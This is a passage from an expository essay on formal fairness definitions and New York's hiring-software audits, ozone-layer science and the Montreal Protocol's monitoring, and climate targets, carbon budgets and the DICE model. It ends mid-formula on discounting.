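Chouldechova showed that the unequal error rates followed from simple arithmetic. Suppose a share $p$ of a group of $N$ people will reoffend. The tool misses a fraction $FNR$ of them, so it correctly flags $(1-FNR)\,pN$. Its positive predictive value, $PPV$, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, so for each correct flag it makes $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

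$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

Suppose the tool has a $PPV$ of 0.6 and an $FNR$ of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, along with about 233 of the 500 who will not reoffend, or 47 percent. In the second group, 300 people will reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them, along with 140 of the 700 who will not, or 20 percent. The tool performs equally well in both groups by two reasonable standards, but by a third, the false positive rate, it performs much worse in the first group, only because the base rates differ.

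A designer can close the gap in false positive rates by accepting a different disparity. To lower the first group's rate to 20 percent while keeping $PPV$ at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 70 percent of the people in that group who will reoffend, compared with 30 percent in the other group. Or the designer could let $PPV$ differ between the groups, but then a high-risk label would imply a different probability of reoffending in each.

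Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who will reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who will not. Call those averages $u$ and $v$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

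$$p=p\,u+(1-p)\,v,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\,(1-u)=(1-p)\,v$$

Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this only if $u=1$ and $v=0$, which means that the tool predicts perfectly. The theorem therefore has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. A tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when it is close to one of these exceptions, so accepting near-equality helps little. Replacing the software with people doesn't help either, because the theorem applies equally to a judge's own probability estimates.

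These results don't determine which condition a court should give up. Hardt and colleagues found a further limit on any test that uses only group membership, predictions and outcomes. Such a test can't distinguish between two situations with identical statistics, even if the gaps between groups have different causes and people might call one situation fair and the other unfair.

### The abstraction traps

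In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four co-authors argued that the field was defining its subject too narrowly. They described five "traps" that catch researchers who treat fairness as a property of software.

The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that has to be fair. A developer might equalize the error rates of a risk score, but sentences will still be unequal if judges follow high scores for Black defendants and overrule them for white ones. The portability trap is moving a solution to a setting it does not suit. A cap on false positives protects defendants when a high score means jail, but the same cap on a tool like the PCRA could deny people help.

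The formalism trap is assuming that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness, which includes procedure, such as a defendant's chance to see and answer the evidence. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how people behave, as when a judge starts to feel that she must justify departing from the score. The last trap, solutionism, is assuming that the answer must be technical. If defendants miss court dates because they lack childcare or transport, helping them with those may do more good than improving the prediction.

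These objections resemble the normative gap that Hitzig found in school assignment. The usual reply is that the hidden choices existed long before the formulas, which open them to dispute. Dwork and colleagues observe that colleges and lenders already compare people using similarity measures that outsiders never see, and argue for making those measures public. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogues choices and assumptions that such systems involve. After the COMPAS dispute, a defense lawyer could ask which kind of error a county had chosen to tolerate, and show that it must have tolerated one.

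The reply is persuasive, but it helps only if someone with a stake in the decision can see the numbers and act on them. New York City tried to make this possible for job applicants.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers who rely heavily on software to screen or score candidates. These employers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate to get an impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. For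 tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

This calculation draws on almost none of the research of the 2010s. It is a version of demographic parity, whose flaws Dwork and colleagues had described ten years before the city passed the law. An audit based on equalized odds would need data on how rejected candidates would have performed in the job, which employers rarely have. The law therefore uses a ratio that anyone can compute, and the audits do not measure whether the software picks good workers.

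Even the simple ratio can mislead when data are missing. Suppose another 20 candidates in the example had not stated their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would drop to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues analyzed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that such missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

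Few employers published the required audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with only 11 employers posting both.

The rest may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software's output replaces human judgment, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Two companies could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that test, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

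Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told another team of researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. A bad ratio could help someone sue those clients for discrimination, while staying silent carried little risk. The city can fine violators up to $1,500 a day, but it had received no complaints by September 2024, when Columbia News Service published *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

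The state comptroller, New York's official auditor, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency in charge. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money and staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

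The law did change some employers' behavior. Columbia News Service found that some had stopped using the tools, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them only for jobs outside New York. This might have helped or hurt applicants, depending on how human screeners compared with the tools, and no law requires employers to measure their bias.

### The legal retreat since 2025

Measures of unequal results matter in the United States largely because disparate impact can be illegal, and the federal government has been trying to narrow that doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*.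 The office argued that employers should be liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, so a statistical gap alone would no longer be enough. It also objected that the guidelines push employers into "race-based decision-making". That objection would apply more strongly to the separate cutoffs that Hardt and colleagues proposed for meeting equalized odds.

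The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and states have their own laws. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general have jointly defended the disparate impact doctrine, and that a federal judge has let most of a discrimination case against the hiring-software company Workday go forward.

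Colorado went further than New York in 2024 with its AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions. The act defined the term legally, as unlawful differential treatment or impact. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that the term was unconstitutionally vague. The next month, less than two months before the act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination, according to CFO Dive. Existing anti-discrimination law will still apply to automated decisions, as DLA Piper (2026) explains, but companies will have no separate duty to prevent the harm. Computer scientists had by then spent fifteen years trying to make discrimination precise, but legislators still did not have a definition they were willing to defend.

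Auditors can give a language model the same résumé under different names, which is easier than running the similar tests that economists had long run on human employers. The test checks individual fairness in its simplest form, because two résumés that differ only in the name are at distance zero and should fare equally well. Employers have reason to run such tests. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described growing pressure on employers who screen candidates with AI.

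So far, formal definitions of fairness have changed how people argue about algorithms much more than they have changed hiring or sentencing. Theorists are still proving limits on what such definitions can do, as in *The Pokémon Theorem: Fairness Criteria Can't Catch 'Em All* (2026). In New York's school match, one education department ran the procedure, wanted it fixed and could replace it for every pupil at once. Employers, however, choose their own hiring software, and many would rather not know its impact ratio. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced or increased discrimination.

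## Ozone science and atmospheric monitoring

Ozone scientists can measure the ozone layer and the chemicals that damage it without asking any company for data. This puts them in a better position than New York's auditors, who could learn only what employers chose to show them.

The ozone layer lies roughly 10 to 50 kilometers up and contains 90 percent of the atmosphere's ozone (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, *Expanding the Watch*, 2026). Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. When protecting the ozone layer became a political aim in the 1970s, scientists had already been measuring ozone for about fifty years, but they still had to find out what was destroying it and give governments a practical way to limit the damage.

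### Measuring ozone from the ground

Gordon Dobson, a physicist at Oxford, built his first ozone instruments in the 1920s because he was curious about how ozone varied with the weather. His spectrophotometer compares sunlight at two nearby ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs the shorter one much more strongly, so the ratio between the two falls as the amount of ozone overhead rises. Haze dims both wavelengths about equally, so it largely cancels out. Leaving aside a correction for light that the air itself scatters,

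$$\log_{10}\frac{I_1}{I_2}=\log_{10}\frac{I_1^{0}}{I_2^{0}}-(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,\mu X$$

$I_1$ and $I_2$ are the intensities at the ground, $I_1^{0}$ and $I_2^{0}$ are the intensities above the atmosphere, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ express how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength. The factor $\mu$ corrects for the slant of the sun's rays. The unknown, $X$, is how thick the ozone would be, in centimeters, if all of it were at ground-level pressure and 0°C.

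For one standard pair of wavelengths, $\alpha_1-\alpha_2$ is about 1.8. If the sun is directly overhead and $X$ is 0.3, ozone cuts the ratio to $10^{-0.54}$, or 29 percent, of its value above the atmosphere. If a third of the ozone disappears, the figure rises to 44 percent, a change that is easy to detect.

Dobson units measure the thickness of the layer that all the ozone overhead would form if it were gathered together, with each unit equal to a hundredth of a millimeter. *State of the ozone layer in 2024* (Steinbrecht, Weber and Inness, 2025) gives 300 units, or 3 millimeters, as typical of the middle latitudes. In 1957 scientists set up an international network to standardize the measurements, and around the same time British researchers began taking readings at Halley Bay in Antarctica.

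### Chlorine from spray cans

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are not flammable, have low toxicity and react with almost nothing. The British scientist James Lovelock had invented a detector that could find a few parts per trillion of such gases in air. On a voyage from Britain to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972, he found CFC-11 all along the route, far from any factory, but he thought it was harmless.

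Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gas would end up. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over decades they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off chlorine atoms. In 1974 Molina and Rowland predicted that the chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

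$$\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_3}\rightarrow\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O}\rightarrow\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second removes a free oxygen atom, which could otherwise have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine atom to repeat the cycle. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from the cycle.

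This was a calculation, and for a decade nobody could confirm it by observing ozone loss. The predicted loss also kept changing as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16 percent, but its 1984 estimate was only 2 to 4 percent. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the case for further restrictions looked weaker in 1984 than it had in 1979.

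### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that early spring ozone over Halley Bay, Antarctica, had fallen by about a third. Their Dobson instruments showed that the October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. Chemical models had predicted a slow, worldwide loss of a few percent, and nobody had expected such a large loss to recur every spring in one region.

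A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Its data-processing software marked values below 180 units as suspect but kept them, contrary to a popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software deleted low readings. In 1984 the NASA team noticed that the number of suspect values had jumped the previous October and that they were clustered over Antarctica. The team compared them with readings from the ground station at the South Pole, which were about 300 units for the same period. The station's readings were wrong because its operators had used the wrong settings, but the conflict made the team doubt the satellite. By the time Farman and his colleagues published, the NASA scientists had worked out that their low values were real and had submitted a summary for a conference that August. The satellite data then showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

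Scientists still disagreed about the cause. Some blamed nitrogen compounds that form when the sun is active, and others thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below. In 1986, Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that chlorine was responsible, aided by the icy clouds that form in the Antarctic stratosphere in winter. Most of the chlorine there is normally bound in compounds that don't destroy ozone, but reactions on the cloud particles convert it into forms that sunlight can break apart in spring.

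In August and September 1987, researchers flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold air over Antarctica. An instrument built by James Anderson of Harvard measured chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the two reactions. In late August the air inside the vortex already held more than a hundred times the usual amount, but most of the ozone was still there. By mid-September ozone had fallen steeply wherever chlorine monoxide was high, and even small increases in chlorine monoxide coincided with small decreases in ozone. Rising air could have lowered the ozone but would not have produced the chlorine monoxide. Nitrogen compounds were scarce, whereas they would have been abundant if the solar theory were correct.

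The flights confirmed that chlorine caused the hole, though not through exactly the cycle proposed in 1974. That cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are rare at the altitude of the hole. Chemists found that two ClO molecules can instead combine, and that sunlight then helps release their chlorine again. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the chemicals and the danger, but their theory had not predicted where the damage would be worst.

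### Ozone depletion potential

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, two weeks before the expedition announced its results. The treaty limited five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used to put out fires. A single limit on their total weight would have ignored that some do far more damage per kilogram than others. Separate limits for each compound would have left companies little room to choose which uses to give up first.

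The negotiators used a number called ozone depletion potential, or ODP, to put the chemicals on a common scale:

$$\mathrm{ODP}_x=\frac{\text{ozone loss caused by 1 kg of } x}{\text{ozone loss caused by 1 kg of CFC-11}}$$

CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of 1. Scientists can estimate the ODP of another chlorine compound from four properties. HCFC-22, a refrigerant that companies adopted as a temporary substitute for CFCs, shows how:

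| | HCFC-22 | CFC-11 | Effect on the ODP of HCFC-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine atoms per molecule | 1 | 3 | × 0.33 |
| Molecular weight | 86.5 | 137.4 | × 1.59 |
| Years in the atmosphere | 12 | 52 | × 0.23 |
| Share of chlorine released in the lower stratosphere | 0.13 | 0.47 | × 0.28 |

The second factor is above 1 because a kilogram of a lighter chemical contains more molecules. Multiplying the four factors gives about 0.03, but the treaty uses an older value, 0.055. By that value, 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 count as 55 weighted tonnes and 100 tonnes of CFC-11 count as 100, so a company that replaces the CFC-11 with the HCFC-22 uses ten times as much material but does a little over half the damage.

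For each group of chemicals, a country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its ODP and adds up the results, and the treaty limits the total. Under the treaty, CFC-12, a refrigerant, has an ODP of 1.0, and CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, has an ODP of 0.8. A country that gave up 80 tonnes of CFC-12 could therefore use another 100 tonnes of CFC-113. This flexibility was important to Japan, whose electronics makers relied on the solvent. Halons are in a separate group, so a country could not cut CFCs to use more of them. Halon-1301, a common fire suppressant, has an ODP of 10.

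Ozone depletion potential (ODP) adds up the loss of ozone over a chemical's whole life, so it does not distinguish between damage next year and damage fifty years from now. It also does not measure global warming. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and have an ODP of practically zero but are powerful greenhouse gases. ODP had been a good proxy for harm to the ozone layer, but companies that followed it created a climate problem. Governments agreed to cut HFCs too in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

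### How the limits tighten

As signed in 1987, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up. But it also required governments to review the limits at least every four years, using expert assessments of the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for rich countries to 1996.

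The rules made such changes fairly easy. The parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by an adjustment, which binds all of them without new ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify. The list has grown from eight substances to nearly 100. Developing countries got more time to comply, and since the early 1990s rich countries have paid into a fund that helps developing countries switch. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

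Hundreds of scientists contribute to each scientific assessment under the ozone treaty, which had this standing arrangement before climate negotiators did. The timetable for the latest assessment provided for two rounds of outside review. The executive summary of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is already public and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to an introduction by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs one of the main networks for sampling the atmosphere.

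The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. Estimates of what the treaty achieved depend on models, because there is no second atmosphere without the treaty to compare with ours. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues, CFC use kept growing and the world lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The exact figure depends on the assumed growth, but the chemistry is well tested.

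It also helped the chemists that a few companies made most of the CFCs, and that chemical engineers could find substitutes for nearly all uses without asking people to give up refrigerators. In Sarewitz and Nelson's terms, the substitutes themselves contained most of the cause and effect connecting the problem to its solution, much as a vaccine does.

### The unexpected CFC-11

By 2010 the treaty had banned CFC-11 worldwide for all uses that would release it into the air. What remained should have leaked slowly from old foam and equipment. NOAA scientists kept checking by filling flasks with air at remote sites around the world. To get from the amount of gas in the atmosphere, $B$, to the amount that people release each year, $E$, they start from a simple balance, in which $\tau$ is the gas's average lifetime:

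$$\frac{dB}{dt}=E-\frac{B}{\tau}$$

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas with a lifetime of 50 years. Natural processes destroy about 100,000 tonnes of it a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 60,000.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that atmospheric CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. Changes in the winds could explain part of the slowdown, because they affect how quickly the gas reaches the stratosphere. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north. The team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, while countries were reporting almost no production.

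Flask samples from remote sites could not show which country was responsible. A year later, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and their colleagues used frequent measurements from two islands, one in South Korea and one in Japan, where CFC-11 rose whenever the wind came from certain industrial areas. They used weather models to trace the polluted air back to its source, and found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. China increased its enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped sharply.

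Scientists had used air samples to detect a violation concealed in official reports, but this took them about five years, and they could locate the source only because two stations happened to be downwind. Eastern China accounted for roughly half of the increase in emissions. Much of the rest remained unexplained because few stations covered other regions. The treaty's scientific panel later concluded that regional monitoring was not good enough to identify the sources of such emissions.

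A similar discrepancy in HFC-23 emissions remains unresolved. HFC-23 is a strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, and the Kigali Amendment requires countries to report and reduce their emissions of it. Dulguerov and colleagues compare the 14,200 tonnes that measurements implied for 2023 with the 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes expected from known sources after reported cuts. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily. Measurements can show that emissions far exceed what countries report, but identifying who is responsible also depends on governments' willingness to find out.

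### Leaks from feedstocks

The second test exposed a mistake in the treaty's assumptions. The treaty does not limit the production of ozone-depleting substances for use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Governments exempted feedstocks because the treaty's technical experts estimated in the 1990s that well-run plants leaked only about 0.5 percent of what they produced, and expected feedstock use to decline.

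*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that both expectations were wrong. Feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6 percent of production typically leaks, with 2.5 points escaping during manufacture, 0.5 during distribution and 0.6 when a customer turns the chemical into something else. An earlier estimate, based on comparing emissions in the atmosphere with reported production, was 2 to 4 percent, so two fairly independent methods agree.

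Carbon tetrachloride was the first feedstock to arouse suspicion. Its emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year after 2010, more than a 0.5 percent leak rate, old landfills and other known sources could explain. Scientists now estimate its leak rate at 4.3 percent. Demand for it has grown partly because companies use it to make replacements for HFCs, so the effort to correct one side effect of the ozone treaty has added to another. Manufacturers also need more HCFC-142b, another feedstock, to make a plastic used in electric car batteries.

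To estimate the damage from the leaks, Reimann and colleagues projected the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes, counting bromine more heavily because each bromine atom destroys more ozone than a chlorine atom. With leaks of 0.5 percent from 2024 onward, the total would return to its 1980 level in 2066. At present rates, it would do so in 2073, about 7 years later (range 6 to 11). Eliminating the leaks would bring the date forward only to 2065, so nearly all the benefit would come from reducing them to 0.5 percent, the rate that experts in the 1990s assumed factories were already achieving.

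The projection depends on guesses about demand. Demand for carbon tetrachloride is especially hard to predict, because less of it should be produced to make HFCs and more to make their replacements. The basic finding does not depend on the projection. For three decades, governments had applied a figure for good factories to all factories, and atmospheric measurements eventually showed that it was too low.

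### Recovery and the monitoring network

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor the scientific assessments of ozone. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 values by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. Outside the polar regions, ozone can recover before chlorine does, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

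Scientists define the Antarctic ozone hole as the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and at its worst the missing ozone weighed 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole, however, was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, more than twice the area of the United States, and ozone over the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units on October 17 (NOAA, 2026).

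The difference came mostly from the weather. Large atmospheric waves usually disturb the polar vortex, but in August and September 2026 they were weak, so the vortex stayed large and cold and more of the destructive clouds could form. NASA's Newman estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Suzanne Paulson, an atmospheric scientist at UCLA, was more cautious, even after the small hole of 2025. In *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, she told Kovac (2026) that little can be learned from a single year and that the hole has been healing more slowly than scientists had predicted.

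The weather changes so much from year to year that only long, very stable records can show a slow recovery in ozone. Satellites cover nearly the whole planet, but scientists need ground instruments to check them for drift. More than 50 Dobson instruments and 85 of a newer type, the Brewer, still do this work in 55 countries. They must stay accurate to within about 1 to 3 percent for decades, so technicians bring them together to compare them with reference instruments, the Dobsons every five years and the Brewers every two.

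Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), citing WMO, reported that this network is now shrinking. Many of the instruments are old, and Japan has closed the center that checked instruments in Asia and the southwest Pacific. The International Ozone Commission, a body of ozone scientists, has warned that long-running satellite, balloon and ground programs could lose their funding. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's parties discussed building stations to track controlled gases in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South. They acknowledged the need but could not agree on the terms for host countries, and the Ozone Secretariat recorded no decision.

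## Climate targets and integrated assessment models

Carbon dioxide comes from most of the world's power stations, vehicles and cleared forests, whereas the Montreal Protocol limited a short list of chemicals that a few companies made. The governments that signed the UN climate convention in 1992 could not agree on how much carbon dioxide was too much. Article 2 commits them to keeping greenhouse gases below a level that would cause "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but it doesn't specify the level. Diplomats and scientists later turned the phrase into a maximum temperature. Physicists converted the temperature into a quantity of carbon dioxide, and economists tried to calculate what each tonne should cost.

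### Where two degrees came from

The economist William Nordhaus of Yale University was the first to suggest a two-degree limit, writing in the 1970s that warming of 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. In *Three views of two degrees*, Jaeger and Jaeger (2010) trace the target to this passage, for which Nordhaus offered no data. By 2010 he had forgotten suggesting two degrees. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), he had called the limits he was analyzing "arbitrary standards" and hoped to work out better ones later.

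In 1995, the German government's advisory council on global change calculated a warming limit of 2°C. It put the highest average temperature of roughly the past 800,000 years at 16.1°C and added half a degree of tolerance, for a maximum of 16.6°C. This was 1.3°C above the average at the time, 15.3°C, and adding the 0.7°C of warming that had already happened gave 2°C. Without the tolerance, the limit would have been 1.5°C.

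The European Union's environment ministers adopted the limit in 1996. According to Hare (2008), they added that carbon dioxide should therefore stay below 550 parts per million. Scientists now estimate that doubling carbon dioxide from its preindustrial level of about 280 parts per million would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. At 550 parts per million, warming would reach nearly 3°C, so the two limits were inconsistent.

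Governments described a 2°C limit on warming as "the scientific view" in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had never recommended it. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin found in *2°C* (2011) that negotiators had considered several linked targets, including limits on greenhouse gas concentrations, but could agree only on the temperature target, which was the easiest to understand and the least directly binding. Pielke Jr. suggests in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered* that climate policy might do better with other targets.

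Jaeger and Jaeger accept that neither science nor economics establishes 2°C as the one correct limit, but defend it as a focal point, a number around which many governments can coordinate. The climate scientist Richard Betts makes a similar case in Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) by comparing it to a speed limit. The danger at any speed depends on the car, the driver and the road, but setting a separate limit for every trip would be unworkable. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a speed limit also needs enforcement.

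Low-lying island states had campaigned for a limit of 1.5°C because they expected 2°C of warming to submerge some of their territory. When governments formally adopted 2°C at Cancún in 2010, they promised to review whether it was strict enough. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, the islands and their allies won a compromise to hold warming "well below" 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments did not ask the IPCC for a full report on the lower limit until then. The report, published in 2018, projected that 70 to 90 percent of coral reefs would be lost at 1.5°C and more than 99 percent at 2°C.

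### The carbon budget

A temperature limit does not tell a government how much coal it can burn. The link comes from a convenient regularity in the climate. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but as emissions accumulate, the oceans also become less effective at absorbing carbon and heat. The two effects roughly cancel, so warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total that people have ever emitted:

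$$\Delta T_{\mathrm{CO_2}}\approx \mathrm{TCRE}\times E_{\mathrm{total}}$$

Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C, a ratio called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE). Any temperature limit therefore implies a maximum total of carbon dioxide emissions, and the part not yet emitted is the remaining carbon budget.

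Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, start from human-caused warming of 1.24°C, the average for 2016 to 2025. They expect other pollutants to add 0.10°C, partly because cleaner air will contain fewer of the particles that reflect sunlight. For a limit of 1.5°C, that leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide:

$$\frac{1.5-1.24-0.10}{0.45}\times 1000\approx 360\ \text{billion tonnes}$$

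This budget runs from the middle of the decade, so they subtract 213 billion tonnes for emissions between then and the end of 2025, and another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost. After rounding, this gives their published budget of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, a little over three years of emissions at the 2025 rate.

That budget gives only a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. For an 83 percent chance, Forster and colleagues calculate a budget of 30 billion tonnes, less than one year's emissions. For 2°C, the budgets are 1,050 billion tonnes for a 50 percent chance and 690 billion for an 83 percent chance.

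The choice of probability is a political judgment about risk, and the science adds large uncertainties. The budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants, and that is more than the amount left for 1.5°C. The estimate also changes with each new assessment. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) notes that the 1.5°C budget stayed at 130 billion tonnes although people had emitted another 42 billion, because the estimate of human-caused warming had risen by less than scientists expected. The newest figure, from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, is 150 billion tonnes. For 1.5°C, these revisions are as large as a year's emissions, but they make little difference to the much larger budget for 2°C.

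### Nordhaus's DICE model

A carbon budget shows what a limit requires but not whether the limit is worth its cost. Nordhaus spent most of his career on that second problem and shared a Nobel prize for it in 2018. His DICE model, short for Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is the best-known integrated assessment model, which means a model that links the economy and the climate in one set of equations. With the numbers from its 2016 version, it works like this:

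1. **Output.** The world economy produces $Y=AK^{0.3}L^{0.7}$, where $K$ is capital, $L$ is population and $A$ is the level of technology.
2. **Emissions.** Industry emits $E=\sigma(1-\mu)Y$, where $\sigma$ is the carbon dioxide per dollar of output without any climate policy and $\mu$ is the share that policy eliminates.
3. **Temperature.** A few equations for the air and oceans convert emissions into warming, $T$.
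4. **Damage.** Warming destroys a fraction of output, $D=0.00236\,T^2$, which comes to 2.1 percent at 3°C and 8.5 percent at 6°C.
5. **Abatement.** Cutting emissions costs another fraction, initially about $0.074\,\mu^{2.6}$. Eliminating half of emissions costs 1.2 percent of output, but eliminating all of them costs 7.4 percent, because the cheap cuts come first.
6. **Welfare.** People consume or invest what remains, $(1-D-0.074\,\mu^{2.6})Y$. A computer searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare over several centuries, counting later welfare for less.

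The model's optimal path has changed considerably. In results Nordhaus published in 2008, it led to about 3.5°C of warming by around 2200. In the 2023 version, by Lint Barrage and Nordhaus, it led to about 2.6°C by 2100. Both are well above the temperature limit governments have adopted, and much of the difference from that limit depends on how much weight the model gives to the future.

### Discounting

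Damage of $X$ dollars in $t$ years has a present value of $X/(1+r)^t$, where $r$ is the discount rate. At 2 percent, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $138 today. At 5 percent, it is worth less than $8. Spending $50 today to prevent that damage therefore looks worthwhile at 2 percent but not at 5 percent.

Economists usually build the rate from the Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

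$$r=\rho+\eta g$$

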